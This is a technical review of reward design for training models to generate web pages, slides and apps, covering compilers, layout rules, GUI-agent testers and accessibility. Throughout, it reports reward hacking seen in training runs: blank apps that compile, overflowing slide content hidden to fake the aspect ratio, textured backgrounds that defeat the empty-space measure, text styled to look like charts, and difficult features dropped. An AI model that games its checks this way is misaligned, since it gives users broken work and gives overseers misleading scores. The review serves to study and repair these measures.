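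Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write apps with React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces. In one run, they used no judge and based the reward only on a compiler, which translates the code into a form browsers can run, and a linter, which flags likely mistakes. The model learned to write apps that compiled but displayed a blank page. The share of test apps that compiled rose to about 74%, while their quality, as rated by a vision-language model, stagnated.

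One app was supposed to be a crop rotation planner. Its code contained a heading, two labelled number fields with unclosed quotation marks, and a string of meaningless words. It passed the automatic checks, but the browser displayed nothing. The "compile rate" in these experiments also covered rendering, since an app failed if the browser couldn't take a screenshot of it, but a blank screenshot counted as a success.

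A test for blank screenshots would have caught this app, but it probably wouldn't have solved the problem. If the quotation marks were closed, the heading and two number fields would pass the test, but the app still couldn't plan crops.

Adding a judge that read the source code and scored whether the app did its job removed the failure. A code-only judge had hardly improved the look of AesCoder's pages, but the two results are compatible because meaningless filler is much easier to spot in code than poor spacing is. A second judge that looked at the screenshot improved the apps further, but training worked without it. Yang, Xiao and colleagues generally ran each setup only once. They also used small models, and larger ones might exploit a compiler differently.

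### Slides that fit because the model cut them off

Layout rules ask for more than a page that appears. They suit slides particularly well, because a slide has a fixed shape, normally 16:9. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large general-purpose model, describes reinforcement learning on slides written in HTML, with a reward on three levels:

- Rules for the code cover positions, spacing, colours and fonts. This level also looks for invented and duplicate images.
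- Measurements in the browser cover the actual width, height and position of each element, which can differ from what the code declares.
- Checks on the finished picture look for problems such as unusual areas of empty space.

During training, the model cut off content that was too long for the slide and manipulated the spacing excessively. Both tricks satisfied the measurements without improving the layout. The GLM-5 team repaired the renderer to prevent this but gives few details.

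Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe such repairs more fully in a related project, *AeSlides*. They trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model from the same family, using four measures: the slide's shape, empty space, overlapping elements and visual balance. To measure the shape, they opened the slide in a browser window 10 pixels high, read the full height of the content, and resized the window to match.

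A slide 1,280 pixels wide should be 720 pixels high. If its content needs 900 pixels, the ratio is 1.42 instead of 1.78. The model can correct the ratio by putting everything in a box 720 pixels high with the setting "overflow: hidden", which tells the browser not to show whatever doesn't fit. The slide then measures exactly 16:9, but the bottom 180 pixels of its content are hidden. If a slide has too little content, the model can use the setting "min-height" to stretch the page to the required height.

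Pan and colleagues remove these settings before they measure the slide, so the slide in this example would measure 900 pixels again. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed the tiny-canvas trick in vector drawings in a similar way.

The measure of empty space also needed a fix. It looks for areas where the brightness hardly varies, and the model got around it by adding textured backgrounds and background images. Pan and colleagues now remove background images and blur the picture slightly before measuring empty space.

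The share of slides with the right aspect ratio rose from 40% to 92% in *GLM-5*, and from 36% to 85% in AeSlides, which allows a deviation of 5%. These figures are meaningful only if the renderer has been repaired, because a slide with its bottom cut off also has the right aspect ratio. *GLM-5* also reports far fewer overflowing pages, but cutting off content would also reduce overflow.

Human ratings are therefore important here. People preferred GLM-5's slides to those of its predecessor GLM-4.5 in 67.5% of comparisons overall and 57.5% for layout. The two models differ in more than the slide reward, so the reward may explain only part of this preference. AeSlides gives a better test of the reward because it starts from a single model. That model's average human rating rose from 3.31 to 3.56 when the reward was the four measures, but only to 3.35 when it was GPT-5-mini's ratings of the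 screenshots.

One reason for the difference is that model judges are bad at geometry. When Pan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether slides had the right shape, it accepted nearly all of them, including some that were almost square.

A model can do well on all four measures and still produce dull slides. Pan and colleagues also trained a version without the KL penalty, which did better on all four and gave 95% of its slides the right shape. But it had stopped using most of its designs and kept reusing a few conservative templates, and none of the measures covered variety.

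### Rules that drive a model away from charts

A rule about one kind of element can also teach a model to avoid that element. CogEvol's slide reward weights a content judge at 0.6 and a set of layout rules at 0.4. The rules cover use of space, overlapping elements, overflowing tables and chart geometry. A chart must be one of nine types, with its data in an exact format, so a real chart can go wrong in many ways. The model began to imitate charts with styled text, which the chart rules didn't cover.

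The CogEvol team responded by penalising fake charts. The rules went through five versions, each fixing something the model had just learned to exploit. The team doesn't say how it recognises fake charts or how common they were. In later manual tests, overlapping charts still turned up on the same briefs as before, so the rules hadn't solved the problem of real charts either.

A bug caused some of the failures. For a while, the program converted coordinates in the wrong order, which weakened the layout rules, and training favoured content at the expense of layout. At the worst point, the content score had risen by 0.46, the layout score had fallen by 0.31, and 45% of slides had a severely broken layout. After the fix, both scores improved together. A developer who saw only the falling layout score might have given the rules more weight instead of repairing them.

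The fake charts resemble the missing revisions in ReLook because in both cases the model could avoid losing points by no longer attempting something difficult. Pan and colleagues saw the same thing when they explicitly penalized the model for exploiting their measures. It quickly stopped producing the kinds of design that were prone to errors, so they fixed the measures instead.

Layout rules can also be wrong about individual slides. Pan and colleagues compared their measures with trained annotators' judgments. Their reported scores for overlapping elements imply that only about 42% of the slides their rule flagged had the fault according to the annotators, and that the rule found about 54% of the slides that did. A gate based on this rule would give zero to more slides without the fault than with it. The rule is more useful as a graded score, because slides with overlaps did tend to score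 worse than slides without them.

### When every page in the group fails

The model learns nothing from a GRPO group if a strict gate gives every page in it zero. If each page renders independently with probability p, all eight pages in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸.

| Pages that render | All eight fail | Exactly one renders | Two or more render |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 6% |
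| 20% | 17% | 34% | 50% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 9% | 89% |

At ReLook's starting rate of 40%, the gate wastes few groups. At 5%, it wastes two-thirds of them.

Groups with a single working page teach the model to produce pages that work, but nothing about quality. The working page gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the judge gives it 0.1 or 0.9, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. When 5% of pages work, only 6% of groups contain at least two working pages to compare. Early training therefore rewards any page that renders, and nearly empty pages are the easiest to render.

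The figures in the table are also optimistic, because some briefs are harder than others. Suppose pages render 75% of the time for half the briefs and 5% of the time for the other half. The average is still 40%, but all eight pages fail in 33% of groups instead of 1.7%, and almost all of those groups come from the hard briefs.

The simplest remedy is to start with a model that can already write working pages, usually because it has been trained to imitate examples. The same checks can filter those examples first. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) describes a filter that removes examples with rendering failures, overflow or overlapping content before this training. Across two models, three mixtures of examples and two benchmarks, filtering raised the final score in 8 of 12 comparisons and lowered it in the other 4. Working examples help, but discarding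 the rest can also remove useful ones.

Another remedy is partial credit. In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a model to build slide decks. Their rendering reward gives up to 0.4 for writing the requested number of slides, up to 0.3 for the share that renders, and 0.3 if the required HTML elements are present. If the model writes six of ten requested slides, three of them render and the elements are present, it gets 0.24 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.69 instead of zero. They needed partial credit more than most because their groups contained only two decks. With a strict gate and a 40% success rate, both decks would score zero 36% of the time.

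However, a deck of meaningless text can easily earn partial credit. It gets full marks for rendering if it has the right number of slides and the right elements. It can also satisfy Kumar and Arunachalam's structural rules, which check for a title, the number of sections, the number of words and whether the sections contain text. Rendering and structure make up 30% of the total reward. The other 70% depends on appearance, content and whether another model can reconstruct the brief from the slides, so filler wouldn't score well overall, but it would beat an ambitious deck that failed completely.

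Graded layout scores have a similar benefit. Pan and colleagues' aspect-ratio reward falls gradually as a slide departs from 16:9, and faster if the slide is too tall. With all four measures combined, only 0.14% of groups had identical scores throughout, compared with about 30% when GPT-5-mini rated the screenshots. Anything that doesn't render still gets zero.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues used the compiler's error messages to decide which code to penalize. The line with the error gets the full penalty, and lines one, two or three away get 75%, 50% or 25% of it. Their version of GRPO compares individual tokens across the group as well as whole pages, so the model can learn from a group in which every page fails. By step 40, more than 80% of the test apps compiled. With ordinary GRPO and the same overall reward, the rate stayed near zero until step 75 and approached 80% around step 90.

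Training can also discard groups whose scores are all the same and draw new ones. *DAPO*, a variant of GRPO that does this and also loosens the limit on increases in a token's probability, reached 80% around step 65 to 70 in the same experiments. The discarded pages still take time to generate and render. At a success rate of 5%, the model has to generate roughly three groups for each usable one, and the discarded groups come mostly from the hardest briefs.

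Finally, a good page can fail because the browser crashes. If this happens to one of eight equally good pages, a strict gate gives that page an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. GLM-5's training pipeline for software tasks records why each attempt failed and excludes those in which the test environment crashed. If more than half of the group is left, it fills the gaps by repeating valid attempts. Otherwise it drops the whole group.

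## Operating the page before scoring it

A page can build, render and fit the screen even if none of its buttons work. To catch this, a tester (a script or a model) has to use the page and record what happens. Testers differ mainly in what chooses the actions and when it chooses them.

Suppose a brief asks for a shop that accepts discount codes, and the generated page shows the code box only after someone adds an item to the basket.

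A fixed script, such as CogEvol's probe, operates whatever controls it finds. It clicks "Add to basket" and records that the page changed. But it has no rule that a discount code should lower the price, so it won't detect when a valid code leaves the price the same.

A planner is a model that writes the whole list of actions before any of them run. Because it has the brief, it can include typing a code and pressing "Apply". But the box for the code isn't on the page yet, so the planner has to predict what it will be called. If the prediction is wrong, that step fails, and the steps that depend on it probably fail too.

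A GUI agent looks at the page after every action before choosing the next, so it can find the box wherever it appears. But it can also misread the screen, click in the wrong place or run out of steps.

| Tester | Cost | What it covers | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | About a second per page | Whether controls respond at all | Passes wrong responses, skips controls it can't use |
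| Plan written once | One planning call, a browser run and one judging call | Features in the brief, if the steps are predictable | Fails features that it didn't know how to reach |
| GUI agent | About 30 seconds and $0.34 per page | Longer sequences, including play | Fails working features that it couldn't operate, overlooks subtle faults |

*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* reports the agent's costs in its training method, WebCatalyst. The agent takes up to eight actions per page, and testing the 80 pages of one training step took about 40 minutes and $27. Much of the delay came from a limit on requests to the model. The whole run had only 40 steps and cost about $1,075. At that rate, a run of 400 steps, the length Jiang and colleagues used, would cost over $10,000.

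*GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined these methods. It replayed prewritten scripts to confirm that defects planted in web apps were visible. When a step no longer matched the page, a model looked at the current screenshot and repaired only that step. This takes fewer model calls than having an agent choose every action.

### The Qwen interactive judge

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team rejected a full agent loop for judging web pages because it needs many model calls and one mistake can spoil every later step. Its interactive judge instead plans all the actions at once.

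Before planning, a program loads the page and extracts its accessibility tree (the browser's list of controls with their names and roles), its current state and the keys it listens for. The system also prepares one checklist of critical requirements and another of details. The judge then works in three stages:

1. The action planner writes a complete list of actions in one pass. It can choose from a fixed set that includes clicking, scrolling, hovering, filling in forms, pressing keys and going to another page.
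2. Playwright carries out the list in a live browser. It records the screen and, after each step, saves a screenshot, any changes to the DOM and any messages in the browser's log.
3. A judge model receives this trace, including frames sampled from the recording, along with the source code. It scores the page against the checklists.

The planner works better with a checklist of what the judge will look for. In an experiment, giving the planner this checklist raised the average rating of Claude Opus 4.7's pages from 1517 to 1532. The average for pages from an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max rose from 1483 to 1499. Without the checklist, the planner had probably left some requested features untested, so the judge couldn't give full credit for them.

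Judging a recording can also introduce errors. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compared a vision-language judge with two human annotators on 518 checkpoints from desktop tasks. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). But the judge wrongly passed some actions whose result was hidden behind another window, and wrongly failed others whose result appeared only briefly. On a web page, a "Saved" message that disappears between two sampled frames could cause the second kind of error, though the record of DOM changes might still show the message.

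The Qwen Team used the judge for rejection sampling. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages for each brief, the judge selected among them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the selected pages. The model's score on the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on QwenWebBench, an automatic benchmark, rose from 1509 to 1545. On the Elo scale QwenWebBench uses, a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of head-to-head comparisons.

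The human evaluation is the better evidence, because QwenWebBench uses the same interactive judge. The 36-point gain is probably more than noise, since ratings from repeated runs had standard deviations of at most 11.4 points. But the team didn't compare the results with those from fine-tuning on randomly chosen pages or on pages chosen by a static judge, so some of the gain may come from extra training on the model's own pages, not from the interactive judge.

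Best-of-4 selection also optimizes only weakly against a judge, so these gains provide little evidence about whether a model could learn to fool it. The team's reinforcement learning runs are more relevant to that question. In those runs, code grew longer under the static judges but not under this one.

### A visual reward that also improved function

Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, compared a purely visual reward with one that also operates the page. They trained Qwen2.5-14B by imitation on 6,000 examples and then continued with PPO, the older reinforcement learning method. One version learned from a vision model's rating of the screenshot. The other used a combined reward, which they call VisRL:

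r = 0.6 × vision + 0.3 × interaction + 0.1 × code analysis

The reward also includes small bonuses and penalties. For the interaction term, a script numbers the controls on the page, a vision model proposes a list of actions, and Playwright carries them out. The score is the share of actions that succeed. An action succeeds if, for example, the expected text appears or the number of page elements changes.

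The final test used a different procedure, which makes it more independent of the reward. A GUI agent worked through prepared test cases, taking up to 15 steps for each task. Full completion counted as 1, partial completion as 0.5, and a page that didn't build as 0. The table shows the results on 149 general tasks, such as dashboards and games. The last column divides the overall score by the share of pages that built.

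| Training | Build failures | Overall score | Function tests only | Score among pages that built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 56.3% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 60% |
| Vision-only reward | 41.4% | 38.8% | 39.9% | 66% |
| Combined reward | 36.1% | 41.8% | 44.3% | 65% |

The vision-only reward gained 12.7 points, compared with 15.7 for the combined reward, and it clearly improved function too. This counts against any general claim that visual rewards make pages stop working. The combined reward gained 3 points more because more pages built successfully, since the pages that did build worked about equally well under both rewards.

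A visual reward can help a model learn to write code that runs, because a page that doesn't build makes a bad screenshot. The vision model's rubric gave zero to blank pages and visible error messages, and up to 2 of its 4 basic points for visible components such as buttons, forms and charts. When more than half of a model's pages fail to build, writing code that runs is an easy way to get a better screenshot. CogEvol's games, which a visual reward damaged, worked better to begin with and so had more function to lose.

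Results for a smaller model, MiMo-7B, fit this explanation. Its score rose from 23.8% after imitation to 27.1% with the vision-only reward and 33.4% with the combined one, while build failures fell from 58.7% to 51.4% and 40.2%. Among the pages that built, the score was 56% to 58% in all three cases. The combined reward also penalized invalid code directly, so operating the page may have contributed little to the increase in successful builds.

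The 3D tasks give better evidence for interaction tests, because all three versions of the 14-billion-parameter model built every page. The vision-only reward raised the score on function tests from 26.2% to 35.0%, but mostly through features that only partly worked. The share of tests passed in full rose only from 19.7% to 21.0%, compared with 30.1% under the combined reward.

Tsai and colleagues also trained with each part of the reward separately. The vision reward alone produced attractive pages that worked less well than those produced with the combined reward. Code analysis alone kept pages building successfully but improved neither looks nor interaction. Interaction tests alone produced pages that worked but were visually simple.

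They then varied the weights, keeping code analysis at 0.1. Moving weight from vision to interaction raised the share of pages on which every proposed action succeeded from about 0.28 to 0.37, and the share that built successfully from about 0.58 to 0.64. Visual scores were highest, around 0.70, when vision had a weight of 0.8. Their chosen weights, 0.6 for vision and 0.3 for interaction, are a compromise between visual quality and working interactions.

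The way the tests are chosen may explain the simple pages. The vision model proposes actions for the controls it finds on the page, so a page with one working button can score 100%. A page with ten controls, eight of which work, scores about 80%. The generating model could raise that to 100% by deleting the two broken controls instead of repairing them.

### Simpler graphics for a higher score

WebCatalyst, published in November 2026, ran into the opposite problem from CogEvol: its games worked better but lost graphics and features.

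One model judged each action from the screenshots before and after it, and another combined these judgments into a page score from 0 to 100. Appearance counted for 15% of that score, and visual stability for another 15%. But the judges were too lenient about plain graphics, so the model being trained was exploiting a flaw in how they measured appearance.

The WebCatalyst team's remedy, called Visual Anchor, compares each page with a reference. GPT-5.5 writes a reference page for every brief before training, and the GUI agent operates it. The system then takes the highest-scoring screenshot of each page, so that it doesn't compare a title screen with a game in progress. A judge rates how much worse the new page looks, from 0 to 100. With R for the page score and D for this visual penalty, the reward is

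r = (R − D) / 100

If a plain game has a page score of 80 and a richer one has 72, the plain game gets the higher reward without the anchor. With visual penalties of 30 for the plain game and 5 for the richer one, the rewards are 0.50 and 0.67, so the richer game gets the higher reward. D is zero for any page that looks at least as good as its reference, so the model gains nothing from the anchor by making such a page prettier.

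The team added the parts of its method one at a time. WebGen-Bench contains 101 ordinary website briefs, and the other columns come from a separate benchmark of small games.

| Training | WebGen-Bench | Game appearance | Game function | Game total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| GUI judge | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| With the model's own earlier pages as the anchor | 55.5 | 82.7 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
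| With GPT-5.5's pages as the anchor | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 | 70.3 |
| With GPT-5.5's pages and Action-Trace Credit | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 |

The GUI judge alone raised the WebGen-Bench score but made games worse overall, so a developer who tested only ordinary websites would have missed the decline.

Using the model's own earlier pages as the anchor worked almost as well as using GPT-5.5's. This makes sense if the anchor mainly stops the graphics from getting worse. But several scores fell later in the run with the model's own pages, whereas the run with GPT-5.5's pages stayed fairly stable.

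The last row changes which code gets the credit. Instead of treating every token of a page alike, Action-Trace Credit records which JavaScript functions run during a successful action and gives their tokens a different weight:

w = 1 ± 0.5 × 0.9^d

The sign is positive if the page scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. The function at the end of the chain of calls has d = 0, the function that called it has d = 1, and so on. Code that directly carried out a successful action therefore gets a weight of 1.5 on an above-average page and 0.5 on a below-average one. Code that took no part in a successful action gets a weight of 1. A final rescaling keeps the page's average advantage the same.

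With this change, the function score rose by 5.0 points and the appearance score by 5.2. The gain in appearance is surprising for a method that singles out working code. The team gives only one result for each setup, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

The choice of judge also mattered. Training with the weaker Qwen3.6-27B operating and judging the pages raised game function to 62.4 but lowered appearance to 75.4. The anchor was apparently still in place, so it may not protect appearance when the judge is poor. Training with the newer Qwen3.8-27B raised both scores, to 61.0 and 83.8.

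The researchers had also tried out more than 70 pages themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. Their ratings correlated at 0.61 with the weaker judge's scores and 0.84 with the newer one's. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.07 from the source code alone, and 0.31 with screenshots and a rubric. These results strongly support operating the page, but they somewhat overstate the benefit because the researchers rated pages by a simplified version of the GUI judge's criteria.

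### How often the testers are wrong

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured testers' errors on 502 small checks of whether a particular task is possible on a particular page. Two models answered from the code, while a GUI agent, UI-TARS-1.5, tried the task. The paper reports accuracy, precision (the share of passes that are correct) and recall (the share of working features that pass). The error rates in the last two columns follow from those figures.

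| Tester | Accuracy | Working features it failed | Broken features it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 75.1% | 10% | about 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading code | 73.7% | 7% | about 51% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 75.1% | 30% | about 19% |

GPT-4.1 and the agent were equally accurate but made different mistakes. A model reading code can find the function behind a button but can't confirm that the button works. An agent that makes a navigation error or misreads the page may report that a working feature is broken.

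Both kinds of tester can also interpret requirements too literally. In one example, the requirement was a star rating for "Demonstration", and the page had one for "Presentation". The instructions were to accept equivalent features. The human annotator accepted the rating, but a code-reading model and an agent both rejected it.

Li and colleagues also built a judging process in which one model planned the tests, the agent ran them and another model summarized the results. It agreed with experts on which of two pages was better 60.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 60.9% of the time when it used code and a screenshot to score each page separately, and 70.3% when it compared the pages directly. The planner's tests were sometimes too vague to distinguish the pages or so specific that a small variation failed, and the agent's mistakes added to the planner's.

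Those models date from 2025, and newer agents can do much better. The judge in *GLM-5* is Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each requirement, it reads the source code, operates the page and checks the program's output before deciding whether the requirement is met. It agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 requirements, and most disagreements concerned visual taste. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 97%. *GLM-5* describes this judge as a benchmark tool, not a training reward, and running such an agent on every requirement of every training page would be expensive.

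High agreement on individual requirements can still leave the verdict on a whole page unreliable. If each verdict has a 94% chance of being right and errors are independent, the judge will get all ten requirements on a page right only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). A reward based on the share of requirements passed is much less sensitive to a single error than one given only when every requirement passes.

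Tsai and colleagues compared their test agent with people on 100 samples from each of three models. The agent and the people both rated completion as full, partial or none. They agreed on 86 samples from Claude Sonnet 4, 82 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85 from the model trained with the combined reward.

Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. The agent and the human reached opposite verdicts on one of Claude's samples, three of Gemini's and five of the trained model's. These counts are too small to establish a difference between the models, and Tsai and colleagues don't say whether the agent or the human passed the page in each case. If the agent tended to pass the trained model's pages when people failed them, that would be a sign of reward hacking.

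More steps made the agent more accurate. Agreement rose from 80% with five steps to 86.7% with 15, and timeouts disappeared. However, the agent failed to locate the right element in 9.0% of cases, up from 3.3%, perhaps because it got far enough to look for elements that were harder to find.

All of these testers knew what to check. GUITAR-Bench shows how much harder the job is without a list. Wang and colleagues planted 95 defects in 20 web apps and asked agents to find whatever was wrong within 300 actions. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, found 69 and missed 26 (27.4%). It never reached 5 of the missed defects. For another 11, it saw the relevant part of the screen but didn't take the actions needed to expose the fault. It exposed the remaining 10 but didn't recognise or report them.

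In a simpler setup, the same model found only 42.1% of the defects, and the five other models found between 6.3% and 27.4%. One agent tested a Roman numeral converter by entering 421, got CDXX (420), and noted that the converter worked normally. Another defect disabled a "Create" button whenever the search box contained text. None of the six models in the simpler setup found defects of this type, because exposing them requires an unusual combination of actions.

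A larger action budget doesn't solve this. Raising it from 300 to 500 actions improved the best agent's result by only 3.2 points. The apps are more complex than most generated pages, so these miss rates don't apply directly to training. But a judge that gets eight actions and no checklist will probably miss many faults of this kind.

### What wrong verdicts do to training

The Qwen Team describes how wrong passes in software tests reinforce broken code and wrong fails penalize working code, and the same applies to web pages. Which error is more common depends partly on how good the model being trained is. The table applies the error rates of GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 from WebDevJudge to three stages of training.

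| Features that work | Wrong passes, code reader | Wrong passes, agent | Wrong fails, code reader | Wrong fails, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% of passes | 84% of passes | 1% of fails | 2% of fails |
| 50% | 33% | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| 95% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 87% |

Most features that pass early in training are broken, even when an agent operates the page, while most that fail late in training work. So it makes sense to check passes more carefully at the start and retest failures near the end.

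Random errors would only slow training down. A working feature passes GPT-4.1's check 90% of the time and a broken one 44%, a difference of 46 points. For the agent, the difference is about 51 points. With either tester, making a feature work raises its expected score about half as much as it would with a perfect tester.

But the errors are probably systematic. A judge that reads code passes broken code that resembles a working feature, so a model can learn to write more of it. If the judge is an agent that operates the page, the model can learn to leave out features that the agent fails because they are hard to operate, such as small moving targets in a game.

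Leaving out difficult features can raise a page's score if the tests come from the page itself, as in VisRL, but not if they come from the brief. Suppose a page has four simple features that each pass 95% of the time and a difficult one that works but passes only 50% of the time. Its expected score is 0.86. Dropping the difficult feature raises the score to 0.95 if the tests come from the page. If they come from the brief, the score falls to 0.76 because the missing feature fails its test.

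Another way to reduce wrong fails is to separate the tester's mistakes from the page's. WebCatalyst's step judge records whether a failed action missed its target, came at the wrong time, broke the rules of the game or got no response. Only a lack of response points to a fault in the page. A missed click still lowers the page's score, though, because correct execution makes up a quarter of the score for each action.

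Retesting has a drawback too. Suppose a feature passes if the agent succeeds in either of two attempts, with independent errors. The agent then wrongly fails 9% of working features instead of 30%, but wrongly passes 34% of broken features instead of 19%.

Li and colleagues tried a similar rule that passed an interactive feature if either the agent or a code reader approved it. Agreement with experts rose only slightly, from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3. This rule would be risky as a training reward because a model could get a button that does nothing approved by writing code that fools the code reader.

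## Accessibility: defects that leave the screenshot unchanged

Every button on a page can pass a scripted click test even if someone using a screen reader or only a keyboard can't operate any of them.

People who can't use a mouse usually move through a page with the Tab key, which jumps from one control to the next. The control they land on has focus, meaning it receives their key presses. Enter or Space activates it, the arrow keys move within menus, and Escape closes a dialog. Blind users often work this way too, with a screen reader announcing each control as they reach it.

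A screen reader gets its information from the accessibility tree, which the browser builds from the DOM. The tree gives each element a role (such as button, link or heading), a name (usually its label) and a state (such as ticked or expanded). Standard HTML elements supply most of this automatically, and developers can set the rest with attributes called ARIA.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) define what an accessible page needs. Version 2.2 came out in 2023 and became an ISO standard in 2025, according to *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026). Its four principles require that people can perceive the content, operate the controls and understand both, and that the code works with assistive software. Each principle has testable criteria at three levels, from A (the minimum) to AAA. For example, a page must declare its language,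 and a form must describe errors in words, not just with colour.

### Two buttons that look the same

Here are two ways to write a save button:

```html
<button class="save" onclick="save()">Save</button>
<div class="save" onclick="save()">Save</div>
```

If the styles for "save" set the font, border, padding and colours, both lines render the same pixels. Both also respond to a mouse click, so an interaction probe that only clicks will pass both.

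| | Real button | Styled div |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the accessibility tree | Button | Generic |
| Name in the tree | Save | None |
| Tab key | Stops on it | Skips it |
| Enter or Space | Saves | Does nothing |
| Typical announcement | "Save, button" | "Save", as ordinary text |

To repair the div, a developer has to add a button role, make it focusable and write code that responds to Enter and Space. Adding only the role is confusing, because the screen reader announces a button that users can't reach with Tab. An article on master.dev, a site for web developers, describes the same fault in AI-written sidebars. They have smooth animations and even spacing, but are likely to appear in the accessibility tree as generic elements that have no name and can't be focused.

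### What a screenshot can show

| Fault | Visible in a screenshot | Where else it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Faint text | Yes | Colours in the page's styles |
| Tiny buttons | Yes | Sizes in the DOM |
| Error marked only by a red border | Only after someone submits the form | Source code |
| Image without a description | No | Source code |
| Control without a role or name | No | Accessibility tree |
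| Missing or wrong language | No | Source code |
| Focus lost after an action | No | Pressing keys |
| Change that a screen reader doesn't announce | No | Pressing keys and reading the tree |

Most accessibility faults seem to leave the screenshot unchanged. *WebAccessVL* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the violations on 1,500 synthetic web pages and classed 35.8% as related to vision and 64.2% as purely a matter of language. The share that leaves the screenshot unchanged is probably higher than 64.2%, because the vision group includes missing image descriptions and video captions. Someone has to look at the picture to fix these, but the page looks the same without them.

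A judge can also overlook faults that are visible. WCAG measures contrast as

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colour, from 0 to 1. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. A sample page in Fathallah, Hernández and Staab's *AccessGuru* (2025) puts mid-grey text on an off-white background, which works out at about 3.4. Plenty of designers would call that elegant, and a judge of appearance might agree.

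In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) gave a small vision-language model screenshots and source code and asked it to find faults. Before training, its F1 for detecting low-contrast controls was 0%. They conclude that the model relied on the code and largely ignored the screenshots.

### How accessible generated pages are

Human-written pages are a poor standard for accessibility. A 2025 WebAIM survey cited by Fathallah and colleagues found that 94.8% of the million most visited pages failed accessibility guidelines.

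*Human or LLM?* (Suh, Tafreshipour et al., 2025) used two automatic checkers to compare the accessibility of human-written code with that of code from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The models' code was often more accessible, especially in basic features, but the models were worse than people at ARIA. Asking them for accessible code sometimes introduced new faults. These results show that models can beat ordinary web code on the faults a checker counts, but they don't show that a blind person could use the pages.

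A more recent measurement used the keyboard. Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A11yLTLNav*, had Claude Code, running GPT-5.6 Sol, build local versions of 31 well-known websites. A script then pressed keys at random on each site for 30 minutes and checked what happened against a set of rules, such as

G(openModal(d) → X focusInside(d))

G means "always" and X means "in the next state", so the rule requires that whenever a key press opens a dialog d, focus moves inside d immediately. Otherwise the user is still tabbing through the page behind the dialog.

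The script reported 309 failures, and two of the researchers confirmed 274 of them by hand, about nine per site. On one site, pressing a button to reduce a quantity from two to one changed the number but left no control in focus, which someone using a mouse wouldn't notice.

On the same sites, reviewers confirmed only 17 faults from axe, a widely used automatic checker, and 34 from another checker, WAVE. The comparison is uneven because Ge and colleagues ran these two only on each site's first page and left out faults that don't affect blind users. But a checker that inspects a page without interacting with it can't detect lost focus on any page. Even the keyboard script missed, in a single run, at least a third of the 424 confirmed failures that three runs found together.

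The share of WCAG that automatic tools can test depends on whether one counts the criteria or the faults on real pages. Ge et al. and Mehta et al. both say the tools cover a subset of WCAG, but neither gives a percentage. On these 31 sites, axe found about 6% as many navigation faults as the keyboard script did.

There is little evidence from the people affected. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that evaluations often didn't directly involve users with disabilities. Most of the studies dealt with text and explicit page structure, which are the easiest things to check automatically.

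### Whether visual rewards make pages less accessible

No published study seems to have measured accessibility before and after training on a visual reward, so the harm is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it.

A screenshot-based reward may harm accessibility because it gives a real button and a div styled to look like one the same score. Training then reinforces whichever one the better-looking pages contain. Image descriptions, labels and keyboard code also take up tokens that a model with a length limit could use for appearance. A polished design may be easier to build with a div, because the model has to override a real button's default browser styling.

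However, a reward that ignores accessibility doesn't directly push against it, and a KL penalty should help preserve any good accessibility practices the model started with. A judge that penalizes faint text would improve contrast. Visual rewards can also have useful side effects. Tsai and colleagues' vision-only reward improved function, mainly because more pages built successfully.

The most likely outcome is probably a slow drift in accessibility that differs between models. A developer could check for it by running an accessibility checker and a keyboard test on pages the model generated before and after training.

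### Subtracting points for violations

Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11YN*, put accessibility into the reward directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO on 6,800 written briefs, with six pages per brief. For each page, axe-core (the engine behind axe) lists the elements that violate its rules and grades each violation by severity. The reward is

r = max(0, 2 − 0.1·N_minor − 0.2·N_moderate − 0.3·N_serious − 0.4·N_critical)

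where each N is the number of affected elements. A page with three low-contrast paragraphs (serious) and one image without a description (critical) gets 2 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.7.

The result was tested on 300 other briefs. The main measure, the inaccessibility rate, is the sum of violations, each weighted from 1 to 4 by severity, divided by the number of elements on the page. Page size can be inferred from the published totals.

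| Model | Weighted violations per page | Elements per page | Inaccessibility rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18 | about 47 | 0.38 |
| The same model after training | 6 | about 43 | 0.15 |
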